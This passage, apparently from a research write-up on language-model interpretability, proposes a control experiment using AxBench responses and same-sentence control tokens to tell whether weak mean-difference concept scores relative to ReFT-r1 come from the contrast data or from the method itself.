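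To help separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the AxBench responses that contain a concept, mark the tokens that express it, and take control tokens from the same sentences. This would largely cancel the difference between the two writers while keeping the model, layers, instructions and scoring the same. If the score rose towards that of ReFT-r1, the original contrasts were at fault. Otherwise, for concepts with clear anchor tokens, the mean difference itself would be the more likely problem.
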